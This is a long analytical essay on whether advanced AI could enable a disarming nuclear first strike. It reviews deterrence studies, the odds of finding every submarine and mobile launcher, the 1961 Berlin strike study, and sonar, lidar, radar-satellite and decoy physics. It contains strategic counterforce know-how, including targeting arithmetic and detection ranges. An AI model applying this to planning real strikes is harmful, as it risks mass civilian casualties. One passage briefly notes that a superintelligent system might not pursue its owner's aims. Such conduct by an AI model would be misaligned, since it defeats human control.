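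*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, compares pairs of states over time. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs, but a number that large usually means the data contain almost no cases to base it on. With methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the likelihood of war. Pairs with one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict but not more wars, apparently because states take on wider interests after they acquire the weapons.

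In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 attempts at compellence between 1918 and 2001, in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, against 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that a nuclear threat is hard to believe unless something vital is at stake. Sechser and Fuhrmann still consider nuclear weapons very useful for self-defence.

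Other scholars have found nuclear weapons more useful. Avey cites Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, who find that nuclear-armed states tend to prevail quickly in crises with non-nuclear opponents, and Matthew Kroenig, who finds that the side with the larger arsenal tends to win. The findings differ partly because the studies define success differently. Beardsley and Asal include cases in which the opponent only backs down from its own demands, which is closer to deterrence than to compellence.

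None of these studies can settle whether nuclear weapons prevent conquest. Very few states have had them, and most of those were already strong or had powerful allies. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would have been extremely hard to conquer even without nuclear weapons. States that feel threatened are also more likely to build them, so a high rate of conflict among nuclear-armed states may reflect the danger that led them to seek the weapons. Lists of wars also leave out any invasion that a government considered but rejected for fear of nuclear retaliation.

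No nuclear-armed state has been conquered, but the record is too short to rule out a substantial risk. The nine nuclear-armed states have had the weapons for roughly 500 years in total. A standard rule of thumb for events that have never happened puts the highest annual risk consistent with that record at about 3 in 500, or 0.6 percent. At that rate, a single state would have a 26 percent chance of being conquered over fifty years. The true risk is probably far lower, because a conqueror would risk nuclear retaliation, but the record alone can't prove it. Every past invader also lacked the means to destroy the defender's arsenal, so these cases can't show how a defender would fare against an enemy that could destroy its weapons.

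## How complete would a disarming first strike have to be?

A state with super-powerful AI might try to remove a rival's nuclear threat, which no past invader could do. Nikita Lalwani described three ways to do this in the 80,000 Hours interview. The attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched from land or sea, shoot down the missiles the rival fires in return, or disable the command network so that the order to fire never reaches the crews.

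An attacker would probably combine the routes, because each one reduces what the others have to achieve. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads (the numbers here are invented). A first strike that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 30, enough to wreck most of a large country's biggest cities. If a cyberattack keeps a third of those from being fired, the rival launches 20, and if interceptors stop 90 percent of the 20, two get through. Without the cyberattack and the interceptors, the first strike would have to destroy 99.7 percent of the arsenal to leave only two.

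Pimpale relies on this logic. He thinks missile defence will remain implausible against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal but could work against a few dozen surviving warheads. Cyberattacks that only delayed the response could still help by giving the attacker more time to hunt for launchers.

But pursuing one route can also make another harder. A rival that discovers an intruder in its command network may send its submarines to sea and scatter its launchers, which makes them harder to destroy. It would also notice thousands of new interceptors long before they were ready. The multiplication above treats the three routes as independent, so it probably overstates how well the attack would work.

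### The chance of finding everything

Suppose the rival has five submarines at sea and fifty mobile launchers on the roads. The attacker finds each submarine with probability 0.95 and each launcher with probability 0.99. These numbers are invented too, and they are generous to the attacker. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding all 55 is

0.95⁵ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.77 × 0.61 ≈ 0.47.

So an attacker that rarely misses any particular target will still, more than half the time, miss at least one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one, and it would still have to destroy them all.

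Real errors would probably not be independent. A decoy that works against the attacker's sensors once may work everywhere. In the extreme case, the attacker either finds all the submarines or misses them all, and the same goes for the launchers. The chance of finding everything then rises to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, but failure becomes much worse because the attacker misses five submarines or fifty launchers instead of one or two. Finding one target can also make missing another more likely, for example when the search for one submarine draws sensors away from another. The chance of finding everything could then fall as low as 0.25, even though the odds for each target are unchanged.

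The attacker would struggle to find out which of these cases it was in. It could learn from years of peacetime tracking how often it finds the rival's submarines, but not what countermeasures the rival is saving for a war. As Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine, launcher and silo at once.

Surprise would make the search easier. Pimpale considers a peacetime attack "out of the blue" the most feasible version, because mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. If only two of the five submarines are at sea and the attacker knows where everything else is, the chance of finding everything rises to 0.95², or 0.90. An invasion would remove this advantage, because the invaded government would put its forces on alert. The attacker would therefore have to carry out the disarming strike before its army moved, or at the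 same moment.

### What odds would justify a strike?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for how much an attacker must stand to gain. Let *V* be the value of a successful strike, *D* the cost of retaliation if the strike fails, *I* the cost of attacking, and *p* the chance of success. (In the earlier calculation about invasion, *p* was the chance of retaliation.) The expected value of striking is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. If not striking is worth zero, the attacker gains on average only when *V* is larger than

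*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

The table shows this threshold when attacking itself costs nothing.

| Chance of success | Gain needed, as a share of the cost of retaliation |
|---|---|
| 47% | 113% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

A threshold of 5.3 percent is hard to meet because *D* is so large. If retaliation would kill 100 million of the attacker's people, the prize has to be worth more than five million of their lives. A government that values a province at one unit and its main cities at a thousand, as in the earlier example, would need a chance of success above 99.9 percent to strike for that province. It might accept worse odds for permanent control over every other state, which is why the size of the prize matters so much in arguments about AI.

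The formula treats *p* as a known number, but a leader would have only an estimate of it. Lalwani asks whether the president would believe us if we told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Suppose the system's estimate of the chance of success is 99 percent, but he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it has been fooled, in which case the strike fails. His own estimate is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, and the gain he needs rises from 1 percent of *D* to about 12 percent. Better AI would not help much unless it also gave him better reasons to trust it.

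Setting *I* to zero is also unrealistic. Even a perfect strike could kill many civilians and turn allies against the attacker. Other nuclear powers might conclude they were next. Pimpale notes that Britain and France would be committed by treaty to respond if China attacked the United States, so China might have to disarm several states at once. If *I* were a tenth of *D*, the threshold at 95 percent would triple to about 16 percent.

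Tan also assumes that leaders are risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome. Most leaders would probably demand better odds before risking their country's existence. The formula has two other gaps that matter more for nuclear strategy. It treats one surviving warhead as the same failure as three hundred, and it assumes that a state that doesn't strike loses nothing.

### Are a few surviving warheads enough?

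Most academic writers on deterrence think a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy associates this view with the classic theories of mutual assured destruction. On this view, destroying 90 percent of Russia's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States, and trying to do so would only make Russia more nervous.

The alternative is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a rival's weapons could do without expecting to eliminate it. This has long been American policy. Its supporters argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a president who could limit the damage could threaten to escalate more credibly.

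Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the strike. In peacetime, not striking probably means no nuclear war, so even 30 surviving warheads would make the attacker vastly worse off. But suppose a war is already under way and a leader thinks the rival may be about to fire all 600. If damage is proportional to the number of warheads, striking first reduces the expected damage to the leader's country once the chance of that attack exceeds 30 in 600, or 5 percent.

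Damage isn't proportional to the number of warheads, though, because the first 30 would fall on the largest cities and might do half as much harm as all 600. Striking first would then make sense only if the chance of an all-out attack exceeded 50 percent. This favours the academic view in most situations, but that view is least reliable late in a crisis, when leaders on both sides expect the worst.

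An attempt at conquest could create such a crisis. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) points out that leaders who lose a war to the United States typically face prison or death. Leaders who expect that fate could well fire their last 30 warheads, and an invader that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Damage limitation might therefore help an invader that wants a border province, because it makes the defender's nuclear threat even harder to believe. It offers much less protection to an invader that wants the capital.

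### Accurate weapons and low-fallout strikes

Political scientists worried about disarming strikes well before the current interest in AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better technology is making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. "Counterforce" means attacking a rival's weapons instead of its cities. They estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

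If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos and the warheads' failures are independent, about 166 silos survive at the 1985 rate and only two at the 2017 rate. Even at the 2017 rate, the chance of destroying all 200 is about 13 percent with two warheads per silo and 82 percent with three, which takes 600 warheads.

Greater accuracy also makes it easier to aim several warheads at one silo. Ludvik (2017), reviewing the 2017 article in *Article Review 88*, explains that planners used to worry about "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. That was a problem when the first warhead could explode nearby without destroying the silo. If warheads no longer miss, a silo survives the first warhead only if that warhead fails in flight, and a second can make up for the failure.

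An accurate warhead can also be much smaller. It can explode high enough to avoid drawing up the soil and debris that become fallout, and still destroy the silo below. Drawing on Lieber and Press, Pimpale writes that a five-kiloton warhead would be enough if half of all shots landed within 50 metres of the target. With an average error of 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. No intercontinental missile was that accurate in 2017, though some shorter-range missiles had reached 50-metre accuracy.

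A disarming strike with very small warheads could kill far fewer people than one with large warheads. Pimpale cites a 1986 study of an attack on American missile silos with half-megaton warheads exploding at ground level. It estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the blasts and 2.2 to 14.9 million from fallout. Pimpale's own rough guess is that a strike with 0.3-kiloton warheads might kill tens of thousands, but this depends on accuracy that nobody has demonstrated at intercontinental range.

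A low-fallout strike would also work only against targets in known places. The same 1986 study estimated that attacks on bomber bases would kill 4.2 to 6.7 million people, mostly because the bases are nearer to cities. Smaller warheads would reduce that number as well. But an attacker that knows only roughly where a mobile launcher is has to cover the whole area with larger explosions. Lieber and Press themselves cite uncertain target locations, along with jamming and bad weather that can spoil a missile's aim, as reasons to prefer nuclear to conventional weapons. A very small warhead leaves less margin for such errors. An attacker may therefore have to choose between killing fewer civilians and being sure of destroying every weapon.

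Ludvik finds the general trend convincing but doubts that it applies equally everywhere. In their 2017 article, Lieber and Press use Cold War evidence for submarines because the current facts are secret. They analyse mobile launchers on North Korea's roads, and acknowledge in a footnote that the results don't carry over to countries as big as Russia or China. They had gone further in 2006, modelling an American first strike that destroyed even Russia's arsenal. By 2017 they expected the most powerful states to be able to protect their forces and weaker ones to struggle.

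### Would leaders break the nuclear taboo?

Pimpale lists overcoming the nuclear taboo as one of six requirements for an attacker, along with others like finding the submarines and suppressing launch on warning. He argues that a low-fallout strike could meet this requirement by bringing the death toll within the range of wars that governments already choose to fight.

Whether he is right depends on what the taboo forbids. If leaders object mainly to killing millions of civilians, smaller warheads would weaken the objection. Pimpale has some evidence for this, since American leaders in the 1950s recoiled at the number of deaths they expected from a first strike. But if the taboo forbids any use of nuclear weapons, a strike with hundreds of small ones would still be the worst violation in history. Ludvik's research on past crises suggests this broader taboo, because governments that considered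 attacking a rival's nuclear arsenal strongly preferred to use conventional weapons.

Conventional weapons would avoid the taboo, but they have to be more accurate. The most powerful American conventional bomb that Lieber and Press discuss explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon, so it has to hit a silo directly. AI that made conventional missiles accurate enough to do this every time might matter more politically than AI that improved nuclear ones.

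The taboo would also be weakest when an attack was most tempting, because a leader who believes the other side is about to use nuclear weapons may feel that the taboo is already broken. A leader would not have that excuse in peacetime, when surprise would give the strike its best chance of success.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For four years, no other state could have answered an American nuclear attack with nuclear weapons of its own. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its first until August 1949. The United States did not use those years to attack the Soviet Union or force it to abandon its bomb project. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate such an attack, and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

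They also had military reasons. The stockpile was small at first, and the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe in response. In Tan's terms, *D* was far below what it would later become but well above zero.

The monopoly also gave the United States little control over Soviet policy. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949 and surrendered nothing important, whereas Pimpale expects a disarmed state to be at the mercy of its attacker's remaining nuclear weapons and forced to surrender. Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that the United States would destroy their cities over a political dispute, and governing the country would have taken an enormous army.

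Japan did surrender after the atomic bombings, but it was already losing a total war to an enemy that had shown it would use the bomb. So nuclear superiority can help force a surrender when the threat is believable enough. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States was a democracy tired of war, and it chose not to make that threat. Its restraint is weaker evidence of what a more ruthless government would have done with the same advantage.

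### The Berlin study of 1961

The United States came closer to considering a disarming strike in 1961, when the Soviet Union threatened to give East Germany control of access to West Berlin. The American Prospect (1994) says the United States had 185 intercontinental missiles and more than 3,400 deliverable bombs, while the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles in place. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* says the Soviets had 20 or 30, of unreliable design.

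According to a memo from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961), the proposal came from Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had been working at the White House for about a month. Some White House staff considered the existing war plan, SIOP-62, catastrophic. Kaysen suggested a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. Major William Y. Smith summarised the idea for General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961).

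Kaysen did not assume the attack would be perfect, and the National Security Archive, which published documents from the crisis, says he recognised its risks and uncertainties. He hoped that sparing Soviet cities would encourage Moscow to spare American ones and reduce its "irrational urge for revenge". His plan was therefore an early case of damage limitation. If some Soviet weapons survived, it depended on the Soviet government holding back just after a nuclear attack.

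Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the Kennedy administration "strongly considered" a first strike, though that may overstate how close it came to a decision. The National Security Archive describes Kennedy as aware of the plan but more interested in finding ways to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Kennedy also accepted the Berlin Wall, even though the United States could hit about fifteen times as many targets as the Soviet Union could.

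American superiority may have helped keep West Berlin out of Soviet hands, which mattered most to Kennedy, but it did not let him dictate what happened in East Berlin. It was also short-lived. The Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* reports that in 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was told both countries would suffer tens of millions of deaths, whichever struck first.

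### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The cases from 1945–49 and 1961 suggest that leaders need far more than a favourable balance of forces before they will start a nuclear war. But these cases may be a poor guide to what a state with very powerful AI could do after disarming a rival. The United States lacked the troops to occupy the Soviet Union in the 1940s, whereas a state whose AI could run large robotic armies and police forces might find occupation much easier. The same objection applies to Winter-Levy's examples of Vietnam and Afghanistan, where American technology did not bring political control. Those examples still show that defeating an army and governing a country are different problems, and a leader would have to believe that AI had solved both.

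An AI advantage would also be harder to detect than a nuclear one. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it. No comparable test would show that a rival's AI had crossed a dangerous threshold. AI might also take years to spread through an economy and its armed forces, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima was immediately visible.

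An AI advantage would be harder to use for compellence than the atomic bomb was. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, but a state that had learned to track every enemy submarine could not easily prove it without showing the enemy what to fix. If it kept the ability secret, it could not use it as a threat, and the ability would be useful mainly for a surprise attack. Pimpale describes the same choice between open and covert preparation. An open build-up might persuade the weaker state to give in without a war, but it also gives that state time to respond.

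The bomb was also under government control, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. The Modern War Institute adds that a superintelligent system might not reliably pursue the aims of the state that owns it. Kennedy had to decide whether to trust Kaysen's arithmetic and the officers who would carry out the attack. A future leader would also have to trust the system that found the targets, and might have no independent way to check its answer before launching.

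## Could AI find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers?

Silos don't move, so an attacker planning a disarming strike mainly has to search for submarines at sea and launchers on the road. It would have to find nearly all of them at once. Submarines are harder to find because water blocks most of the signals that sensors use in the air or in space.

### Why the sea hides submarines

Radar bounces radio waves off an object and measures the echo. Seawater absorbs those waves because it conducts electricity, so a radar pulse fades within centimetres of the surface. Even the very low-frequency radio that navies use to send orders to submarines reaches only tens of metres down. A radar satellite can detect a submarine in port or on the surface, but not a submerged one.

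Sound travels much farther through water than light or radio waves do, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes. A quiet searcher can use it without revealing itself, but learns only the direction of the noise and perhaps a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. But as Tom Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a missile submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away, which gives it time to avoid the searcher.

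The range of passive sonar depends heavily on the target's speed, and missile submarines on patrol have no reason to move fast. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between Japanese islands that Chinese submarines can use to reach the Pacific. It estimated that a large American or Japanese array on the seabed could detect a fast submarine 50 to 90 kilometres away and a slow one 5 to 63 kilometres away. An array towed behind a ship would detect the slow one at 1 to 6 kilometres.

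Ocean conditions also make submarines harder to hear. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change of direction can alter how much sound gets through by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines, background noise has been rising about tenfold every decade as shipping increases. Submarines have also become quieter, because designers isolate the machinery from the hull and reshape the propellers. Stefanick concludes that passive detection ranges are shrinking even though sonar is improving. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

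False alarms limit how sensitive a sonar system can be. A system searching a large area has to classify faint sounds as submarines or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If it does this a million times an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every ten thousand, it produces 100 false contacts an hour. Its operators can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss more real submarines.

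The hunter also needs luck. If a submarine moves about at random, it may wander into water that the hunter has already checked. Let *T* be the time the hunter needs to sweep the whole area once. The chance of having found the submarine after time *t* is then

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

This probability reaches 95 percent after about 3*T* and 99 percent after about 4.6*T*, but never 100 percent. Suppose a hunter travels at 10 kilometres an hour and can detect a submarine up to 5 kilometres away on either side. It would need about 208 days to sweep 500,000 square kilometres once, and 625 days for a 95 percent chance of finding the submarine. Twenty hunters could reach that probability in about a month, if the defender did not find them first.

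### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

Submarines were once easier to find. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to sail close to the United States because their missiles had short ranges. On the way, many passed between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where the US Navy had laid underwater microphones. In deep water, layers of different temperature and density can trap sound and carry it for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines narrowed it down.

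Longer-range missiles later let Soviet submarines stay in "bastions", protected waters near home. The Americans responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea communication cables. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

In a summary for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy says that Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who have studied this period, think the Soviet Union was sometimes slow to quieten its submarines and to change how it used them. This gave the US Navy an advantage at times between the 1960s and 1980s, although Winter-Levy says it was never enough for a disarming strike. Hiders therefore don't always adapt promptly. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to protect its submarines and still fell behind, even though its rival had nothing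 like super-powerful AI.

The American advantage also depended on conditions that have largely disappeared. A submarine following another by listening alone has to manoeuvre around it to work out its distance, so it must move faster than its target while staying quiet. American submarines could do this against noisy Soviet ones. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain so large an advantage against Russia or China. It also had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. China's missile submarines are probably noisier than Russia's, yet a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began.

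### What AI could add at sea

AI could help find hidden submarines and mobile launchers by combining many signals that are too weak to be useful separately. Winter-Levy describes a system that merges sonar with magnetic sensors, radar satellites, underwater drones, intercepted messages and reports from spies. If a hundred sensors pick up the same faint signal and the noise at each one is independent, averaging their readings makes the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise.

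However, much of the ocean's interference isn't independent, and the averaging requires the sensors to share their data. Normally each sensor does its own detection and sends only a short report. Pooling the raw data would let a computer recognise much fainter signals, but it is difficult to send that much data underwater. The defender could also jam or cut the communication links.

Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Sanchez finds that only AI processing of passive sonar offers a real improvement in detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are safe today. Pimpale is far more optimistic about detection in the long run, but he also doubts that better sonar processing alone would overcome the submarine's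 advantage.

Radar satellites might find a submarine by detecting the slight disturbance that its movement can cause on the surface above. They can look for this at night and through cloud. The disturbance is strongest when the submarine is shallow or fast, so Pimpale thinks the method threatens Russian and Chinese submarines in shallow bastions more than American ones in the deep ocean. Stefanick accepts that the method can work in some conditions, but finds no evidence that it can reliably track submarines that stay deep and slow. A captain who suspects that satellites are watching can therefore make the submarine much harder to detect by slowing down.

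Lidar uses laser light instead of radio waves. Some blue-green light passes through water, and light that bounces off a submarine returns sooner than light from deeper down. This method doesn't depend on the submarine's speed. Pimpale says that lidar can detect submarines within about 200 metres of the surface and that China is working on a system that would reach 500 metres.

A rough calculation suggests that 200 metres is optimistic. Even the clearest ocean water removes about 2 percent of blue-green light per metre. Over the 400-metre round trip to a submarine at that depth, about one part in 3,000 of the light survives, before counting light that reflects off the surface or misses the receiver. For a submarine at 500 metres, about one part in 600 million survives. In coastal water that removes 10 percent per metre, less than one part in a billion billion would return from 200 metres.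 NASA's ICESat-2 satellite, which uses a laser to measure heights and can also map shallow seabeds, reaches only about 40 metres in clear water. A much more powerful system might reach 200 metres in the clearest parts of the open ocean, but not in murky coastal seas.

This matters because China keeps some of its submarines in such waters. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, so a lidar that worked to 200 metres would reach the bottom. But rivers fill that sea with silt, cloud often covers it, and lidar can't penetrate cloud or sea ice. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for a clear day, but the sky would have to be clear over every patrol area at once, unless the attacker could keep tracking submarines it had already found.

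Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, argues that underwater drones are already making submarines easier to find, and that large numbers of them could leave the American submarine fleet vulnerable. Drones are cheaper and quicker to build than attack submarines, and smaller ones are harder to detect. Better AI would help most by making them more autonomous, since a drone following a submarine under ice has to make its own decisions.

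But a drone also has to keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine for weeks. Batteries run down, and diesel engines are noisy. A small drone's microphones sit close to its engine, which makes them less sensitive. Pimpale proposes powering the drones with small nuclear reactors or generators that run on radioactive decay, which would take a year or more to develop. The submarine can also lead its pursuer past its own side's sensors or warships, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing". A drone that reports its position risks revealing itself every time it transmits.

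### Will submarines stay hidden for another twenty years?

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond. One reason he gives is that a hunter has to detect a submarine, identify it and then track it, possibly through weeks of war, while the defender only has to disrupt one of these uncertain steps.

He also argues that new technology helps the defender more, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than off a rival's coast. China announced a plan in 2017 to spend about $300 million on a network of underwater sensors in the South and East China Seas. Russia has been laying seabed sonar in the Arctic. An intruder searching for a missile submarine inside such a network could itself be found. If the defender's sensors would take 30 days on average to find the intruder, and the intruder would take 90 days on average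 to find the submarine, the intruder has a 75 percent chance of being found first. That chance rises if the defender adds more sensors.

A defender can also use decoys, for example by recording one of its own submarines and playing the sound in a loop from an underwater loudspeaker. Shallow water strips out the high-frequency details that would distinguish the recording from a real submarine at a distance. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a more elaborate decoy, an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine. Its stated range is about 1,400 kilometres, but nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works.

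Other researchers expect the opposite. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warns that in the 2050s, when the next generation of missile submarines will still be in service, the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". The two forecasts are partly compatible, since Stefanick's firmest claim covers only the next two decades.

Pimpale's objection is more relevant to super-powerful AI. Stefanick assumes that the United States and its allies will improve their sensors at roughly the same rate as China and Russia. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may well be right if they do, but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead. In that case the defender's sensors near home might not detect the intruder's drones at all. This is a good objection to Stefanick's argument about bastions, but it matters less for American submarines, which rely mainly on the size and depth of the open ocean.

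### Finding launchers on the road

Mobile launchers are easier to detect than submarines because radar and cameras work on land. They become difficult to find once they leave their garrisons and take to the roads in a crisis.

AI is well suited to this search. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Many launchers have also appeared in public parades, which provide pictures for training image-recognition software and clues to the launchers' weight and speed. Software that quickly rules out most of a country leaves a much smaller area to search and, if necessary, bombard.

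The size of the reduction depends on how recently the attacker saw the launcher. Suppose a launcher drives off at a steady speed in an unknown direction, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres (an invented figure). The table shows the area the launcher could be in and the minimum number of warheads needed to cover it.

| Time since last sighting | Area at 40 km/h | Warheads | Area at 80 km/h | Warheads |
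|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.4 km² | 1 | 5.6 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 | 560 km² | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 45 | 5,030 km² | 178 |

Pimpale says radar satellites currently pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. Cutting that gap to a minute would give a launcher less time to move, so an attacker could need dozens fewer warheads per launcher. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached, which is why Winter-Levy lists faster driving among the defender's low-tech options. Launchers can't drive straight across forests and lakes, so the actual areas would be smaller.

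Tracking alone isn't enough, because the launcher keeps moving while the warhead is in flight. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is when firing at it, the launcher could be anywhere in the area given in the table's second row by the time a missile arrives ten minutes later. For a land-based missile that takes 30 minutes, the third row gives the area. The attacker would need to update the warhead's course in flight, use faster weapons or fire several at each launcher.

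Thomas MacDonald modelled this contest in much more detail in *Hide and Seek* (2021), his doctoral thesis at MIT. He designed sets of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and worked out how an attacker would use warheads to cover the remaining uncertainty about the launchers' locations. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found several countermeasures that were cheap or that defenders already had. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to meaningfully undermine mobile missiles.

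The simplest countermeasure is to hide the launcher when a satellite is due and move it once the satellite has passed. This stops working when there are enough satellites to watch continuously. Defenders can also cover roads with metal netting fine enough to block radar, as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Nikita Lalwani, drawing on a later paper by MacDonald, also suggests using decoy launchers, which force the attacker to watch and perhaps strike many more vehicles. In a crisis, she says, a defender could shoot down or disable satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. That would be very provocative, so it is less likely in peacetime.

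The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues, by contrast, that advanced technology is making mobile nuclear forces easier to attack. One reason is that different sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes how radar can spot a suspicious vehicle and an optical satellite can then identify it as a launcher or a decoy. Cameras can also see through metal netting and look straight down into valleys that radar misses because it looks from the side.

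Pimpale describes further measures each side could take. The defender could lay opaque fabric over the netting to block cameras. The attacker could then use satellites with lasers that detect exhaust gases leaking through the cover, though nobody has built one sensitive enough to find a single truck. In response, the defender could run other trucks under the cover, switch to electric power, or seal and ventilate the whole tunnel.

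He thinks netting and decoys would take months to put in place, but later steps would become expensive. By the end, the defender would have something like the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. Its force, which was cheap and could once go almost anywhere, would cost much more and be confined to a few hundred miles of covered road.

So MacDonald and Pimpale disagree less about the sensors than about what happens afterwards. Pimpale thinks the United States or China could build a satellite network that continuously tracks trucks without any help from AI. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a network in 2028. Progress has been slower than enthusiasts hoped. When retired colonel Jennifer Reeves opened *Moving Target Indications from Space* (2026), an Air & Space Forces Association panel discussion, she still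 described this kind of tracking as something that would arrive "soon". Even a working network would not show what was under a roof.

### AI that helps the hider

Edward Geist's "fog of war machine" would protect weapons by adding misleading information to a rival's battlefield data, giving the rival less reason to trust that data. A state hiding its weapons might use AI to make decoy launchers drive and stop like real ones, to generate false radio traffic, or to find paint patterns that confuse image-recognition software.

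The side doing the searching can use deception too. Pimpale suggests launching dummy radar satellites so that launcher crews take shelter far more often than necessary. A launcher that rarely leaves its shelter is almost as easy to target as a silo.

Geist also argues that some search problems may stay intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that faster computers hardly help. Suppose a satellite sees 20 similar trucks, loses them behind cloud and then sees 20 trucks again. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the first set with the second. A computer can quickly find the most likely match between two sets of sightings, but with three or more, no known method is guaranteed to do so in every case.

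This is weak protection by itself, because an approximate answer is often good enough and a more intelligent system might find better shortcuts. Missing information protects the hider much better. If the trucks look identical and could have taken any road, even the most likely match may be wrong. Similarly, Stefanick argues that a system tracking submarines can lose them once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

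Geist's argument therefore holds up only partly against a system far beyond present ones. Such a system might notice flaws in a decoy that no human would think to hide. For example, a decoy truck might bounce too much on rough roads because it is too light, or its crew might never receive fuel. A hider with an equally capable AI could look for the same flaws and fix them, but if only the seeker had one, decoys would become much less reliable. A submarine that is quieter than the sea around it doesn't rely on deception, though, and even a very capable AI can't recover a signal that never reached its sensors.

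Superhuman AI might find submarines and missile launchers in other ways. On land, Pimpale suggests collecting footage from civilian dashcams or scattering sensors disguised as rocks along the roads. At sea, Winter-Levy mentions hacking the systems that states use to track and communicate with their own submarines. An AI that could read a navy's patrol plans wouldn't need to search the ocean. The navy could reduce this danger by giving each captain a large patrol area and letting him choose his own route, so that no computer on shore has a record of it. It would still have to keep its maintenance schedules, sailing dates and crews' phones from revealing when each submarine leaves port.

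### What physics forbids and what is merely expensive

Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because the tools for a disarming strike have been too expensive, rather than physically impossible. He is right about more of the obstacles to finding submarines than it first appears, because physics usually limits a sensor's range, and an attacker can make up for short range by using more sensors.

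A submarine's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the effect falls with the cube of distance. Stefanick says a submarine is magnetically detectable at about a kilometre. Chinese researchers have reportedly developed a superconducting sensor that could work at 6 kilometres, which would need 216 times the sensitivity required at 1 kilometre. Reaching 100 kilometres would need a million times the sensitivity, and at that range natural disturbances and cheap magnetic decoys would mask the signal. AI can't change the cube law, so a magnetic sensor would still have to get close to the submarine.

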